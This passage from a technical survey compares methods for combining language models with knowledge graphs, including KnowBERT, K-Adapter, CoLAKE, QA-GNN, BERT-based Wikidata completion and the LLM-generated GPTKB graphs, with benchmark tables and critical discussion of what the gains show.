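Entity vectors also help with tasks that resemble building a graph. In relation extraction, a system reads a sentence and decides how two marked names are related. KnowBERT scored an F1 of 71.5 on a standard relation extraction test, compared with 70.1 for BERT-large. On another test, it scored about the same as BERT-large (89.1 against 89.2). KnowBERT also did better than BERT-base at identifying the type of thing a name refers to (76.1 against 73.6). In a similar test of relation extraction, E-BERT found 88.5 percent of the right relations, compared with 85.5 percent for BERT-base. Adding the vectors without the conversion matrix improved the score by less than half a point.

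Testing whether such gains come from knowledge requires adding the same machinery without the knowledge. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) did this with RoBERTa-large in *K-ADAPTER*. They froze all of RoBERTa's weights and attached small networks called adapters, each with about 42 million parameters, which take in RoBERTa's vectors at three depths. They trained one adapter on facts, using 5.5 million examples covering 430 relations, to name the Wikidata relation between two entities in a Wikipedia sentence. They trained another on grammar, to identify which word in a sentence each other word depends on.

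Because RoBERTa stays frozen and the adapters don't share weights, a new adapter can't overwrite what an earlier one learned. Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* that systems like KnowBERT, which retrain the whole network, can lose some of their earlier knowledge.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | Entity types, OpenEntity (F1) | Entity types, FIGER (accuracy) | Relations, TACRED (F1) | Questions, SearchQA (F1) |
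|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.2 | 56.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Adapter without knowledge | 76.2 | 56.9 | – | – |
| Factual adapter | 77.5 | 59.5 | 71.9 | 67.2 |
| Grammatical adapter | 76.9 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| Both | 77.6 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 67.3 |

The adapter without knowledge barely changed the results, so extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. But the grammatical adapter, which learned nothing about people or places, matched the factual adapter on relations and beat it on one of the two tests of entity types. Almost any relevant extra training evidently helps an encoder on these tasks, so a higher score is weak evidence that the encoder lacked facts.

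### Training on text and triples together

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *CoLAKE*, went furthest in merging the two sources. Their system trains on sentences and triples at the same time, as parts of a single network of links. For a sentence about Harry Potter, training proceeds in four steps:

1. A program replaces the name with a node for the character and connects it to all the other words.
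2. It picks up to 15 triples about him at random from a set of 21 million Wikidata triples, for instance that his mother is Lily Potter, and attaches them to his node. Each relation also becomes a node.
3. Attention inside the network can pass only between connected nodes. "Lily Potter" can therefore influence the words of the sentence only by way of "mother" and "Harry Potter".
4. Training hides 15 percent of the nodes, as BERT's training hides words, and the network has to recover them. A hidden node can be a word, an entity or a relation.

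To enforce the third step, the program adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the attention score between nodes $i$ and $j$ before the softmax. $M_{ij}$ is zero if the nodes are connected and minus infinity if they aren't, and the softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. The program leaves out the triples half the time, because otherwise the network could identify a hidden character from his triples alone and learn nothing from the sentence.

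CoLAKE starts from RoBERTa-base. The table compares CoLAKE and K-Adapter (with its factual adapter) to plain encoders of the same size. Both studies had every model rank only words found in all the models' vocabularies.

| Precision at one (%) | LAMA's T-REx | T-REx in LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.5 | 23.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| CoLAKE | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| BERT-large | 33.9 | 26.2 |
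| RoBERTa-large | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| K-Adapter | 29.1 | 23.0 |

Both systems beat RoBERTa, the encoder they were built on, but score lower than plain BERT. This doesn't show that BERT knows more facts than an encoder with a graph, because RoBERTa on its own already scores about seven to eight points below BERT. Both research groups suspect the cause is RoBERTa's vocabulary, which is built from bytes instead of letters. It splits many more names into fragments, which hurts RoBERTa when the answer has to be a single vocabulary entry.

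Results on BEAR, which accepts answers of any length, partly support this explanation. RoBERTa-large scores slightly higher than BERT-large, but RoBERTa-base is a little behind BERT-base. Another possible reason is that Wikipedia, the source of the T-REx facts, makes up a much larger share of BERT's training text. Separating these causes would require adding the same triples to BERT.

The useful comparison is therefore between CoLAKE and RoBERTa-base, which CoLAKE beats by 4.1 points. Even that gain may come partly from extra text, since CoLAKE also trained on another 26 million samples from Wikipedia and the comparison includes no RoBERTa trained on the same sentences without the triples. As for K-Adapter's two-point gain, Sun and colleagues point out that its training sentences came from T-REx, the collection that also supplied the test.

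Four points is also a small gain from training on 21 million triples, which probably include many of the facts in the test. A database holding those triples would return the right answer to nearly every query it covered. As in Wallat, Singh and Anand's training experiments, a network trained on a fact in one form can't always produce it in another.

CoLAKE helped most on a relation test built from Wikidata, where it raised RoBERTa-base's F1 from 85.3 to 90.5, even though Sun and colleagues had removed the test's triples from CoLAKE's training data. On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks that need few facts, CoLAKE averaged 86.3 and RoBERTa-base 86.4.

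All of these systems build on encoders with at most 355 million parameters, which stored relatively few facts. A graph would have less to add to the largest current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, and that most of the models' errors were failures of recall. If a graph helps such models, it probably does so by supplying obscure facts when they are needed, or facts newer than the training text.

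### Counting links in ConceptNet

Systems that answer commonsense questions usually keep the graph outside the encoder and reason over it separately. *QA-GNN* (2021) describes a typical system for multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, a language model turns the question and answer into a vector. The system then retrieves the part of the graph around the concepts they mention, adds a node for the question, and uses the language model to score the relevance of every other node. A graph neural network then updates each node's vector over several rounds, using the vectors of its neighbours. The answer's final score depends on the language model's vector, the question's node and a summary of the whole subgraph.

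Such a design could in principle follow a chain of links, for example from a hammer to nails to a carpenter's workshop. *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) examined the components of several such systems to see whether they do. It replaced their graph networks with a very simple counter, which outperformed all the existing networks on two standard question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The paper concludes that the networks may also be doing little more than counting.

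Counting can go a long way on such questions. Suppose the question is where to keep a hammer, and the choices are a toolbox and a bathtub. If $n_r$ is the number of links of type $r$ around the question and an answer, a counter could score the answer by

$$\text{score} = \sum_r w_r \, n_r$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$. The toolbox wins if it has more links of the useful kinds, and no step of inference is necessary. CommonsenseQA makes this easier than most tests would, because its authors started from ConceptNet's links when they had people write the questions.

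The result shows that systems can score well on these question sets by measuring how closely two ideas are connected, which BERT also learns from words that occur together. It doesn't show that ConceptNet is useless to an encoder, since the counter still depends on its links. Those links have exact meanings and can be chained, which was supposed to be the graph's advantage over an encoder, but systems apparently made little use of that.

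Other researchers turn ConceptNet into training material. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues describe a system that matches the triple (population, AtLocation, city) to a Wikipedia sentence about the population of Birmingham. The system then hides the word "city" and trains BERT to choose it from a list in which the wrong options are neighbours of "city" in the graph. On questions that required working out what a pronoun referred to, the system tended to pick the option that had appeared most often in training. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues suspect that word statistics may have outweighed the structured knowledge, though they say this needs more testing.

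### Filling gaps in Wikidata with BERT

Information can also flow from the model into the graph. Graphs are always incomplete, and adding a triple by hand costs a few dollars by one estimate. But editors require more accuracy than most tests of encoders do. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) notes that Google kept an automatically built graph out of production partly because it fell short of 99 percent accuracy.

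They therefore measured how many facts BERT can supply while staying 90 percent accurate. They sorted its answers by probability, accepted them starting with the most probable, and stopped when accuracy dropped below 90 percent. The score is the share of all facts recovered by then. They compared LAMA's T-REx facts with WD-Known, a random sample of almost four million Wikidata facts for the same 41 relations. Unlike LAMA, WD-Known includes subjects with no Wikipedia page and answers of more than one word.

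| Facts recovered at 90% accuracy (%) | LAMA | WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68 | 61 |
| Official language | 37 | 25 |
| Place a city is the capital of | 81 | 0.6 |
| Manufacturer | 86 | 3 |
| Developer | 64 | 4 |
| Place of birth | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Capitals are among the relations BERT predicts best on LAMA, but that success almost disappears on a random sample, which suggests that it depended largely on well-known places. Part of the drop across relations is due to format, since nearly half of the answers in WD-Known are too long for a single gap. After fine-tuning on manufacturers, BERT answered "Len" for Lenovo and "Xiao" for Xiaomi. Adding the full names to its vocabulary raised its score on that relation from zero to 15 percent.

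Wikidata already had these facts. To test BERT on missing facts, Veseli and colleagues sampled 10,000 gaps for each of seven relations. They used the best version of BERT for each relation and kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold that had given 90 percent accuracy. Crowdworkers then searched the web for evidence on 50 answers per relation.

| Relation | Evidence confirms it (%) | Only plausible (%) | Estimated new facts |
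|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 52 | 38 | 1.16 million |
| Native language | 48 | 34 | 5.55 million |
| Language spoken | 46 | 36 | 4.48 million |
| Original language of a film | 56 | 20 | 19,872 |
| Headquarters | 34 | 48 | 3,443 |
| Developer | 50 | 12 | 363 |
| Manufacturer | 20 | 2 | 55 |

Wikidata's native-language entries would grow from 265,000 to an estimated 5.55 million, about 21 times as many. This estimate treats plausible answers as correct, and counting only confirmed ones would reduce it to about 3.2 million. With 50 answers per relation, each total also has a margin of error of around ten points.

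BERT predicts people's citizenship and native language well, even though few of them have an English Wikipedia article, but it predicts manufacturers badly. Veseli and colleagues describe this as a surprisingly strong ability to generalise from correlations, such as the one between a person's name and their language. Poerner and colleagues had already identified this guessing from names. The guesses help an editor who checks each one, and Veseli and colleagues estimate that they could cut the cost of a fact from about $2 to 40 cents. Adding them unchecked would fill Wikidata with statements inferred from people's names, and users couldn't tell these from statements somebody had looked up.

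For manufacturers, a cut-off that gave 90 percent accuracy on known facts gave 22 percent on missing ones. The facts missing from a graph aren't a random sample, so accuracy on the facts it contains can be a poor guide to accuracy on the missing ones.

### Turning a whole model into a graph

Filling gaps in a graph keeps its existing list of subjects and relations. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) discarded both and had a generative model write an entire graph, GPTKB. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then picked out the named things among the objects, such as the university where he worked, and the program asked for triples about each of those. The process reached Alan Turing after two steps and Kyoto after three. The researchers stopped at a depth of ten.

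The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. In a sample of the entities, about 70 percent had no match in Wikidata. The model also introduced relations that Wikidata doesn't have, such as one for people's hobbies, which it used in 24,000 triples. This is evidence for the value of open relations on a much larger scale than the few examples about Turing's colleagues.

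Accuracy was a serious problem. Another language model checked 1,000 of the triples against web search results and rated 31 percent confirmed, 7 percent contradicted, and most of the rest plausible but unconfirmed. Some entities were invented, such as a series of numbered secret agents.

The graph also inherited the model's inconsistencies. It had separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River" and "River Elbe", which gave slightly different lengths for the river. Only 8,000 of its 318,000 marriage triples had a matching triple in the other direction. A schema that declares marriage symmetric would let software add the missing triples automatically, but a graph doesn't get such a schema just by storing facts as triples.

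Stronger models produce more accurate graphs. In a smaller comparison, web results confirmed 38 percent of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, and 78 percent of GPT-4o's. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the full process with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*, producing 100 million triples for $14,000.

The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026), changed the method so that the model identifies what each name refers to as the graph grows. Every entity has an identifier and a short description, as in Wikidata. When a new name comes up, the model receives the triple containing the name and a list of similar existing entries, and checks whether the name matches one of them. The graph can therefore have separate entries for Munich the city and *Munich* the film, and list "The Big Apple" under New York City.

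| | First GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations | 567,000 | 208,000 |
| Sampled triples judged true by a model | 31% | 92.8% |
| Sampled triples judged true by people | – | 94.5% |
| Sampled entities missing from Wikidata | about 70% | 36.8% |

People checked 200 triples and found only 2 percent false. The two versions' accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later check used a more thorough search for evidence. The improvement could also come partly from a stronger underlying model. The descriptions matter, since the judging model rated only 80 percent of the triples true when it didn't have the subject's description. The most common remaining error is merging two different things that have different names. Of the merges between things with different names, 9 percent were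 wrong.

GPTKB 2.0 is still small next to Wikidata, with about one triple for every 43 statements Wikidata had in early 2025. But it gives a model's knowledge some of the qualities that encoders lack. A query returns the same answer each time, and one request can list every entry of a given kind. A user can also trace an entry back through earlier triples to the starting subject, Vannevar Bush. This trail shows which prompts produced the fact but, unlike a Wikidata reference, doesn't lead to a supporting document.
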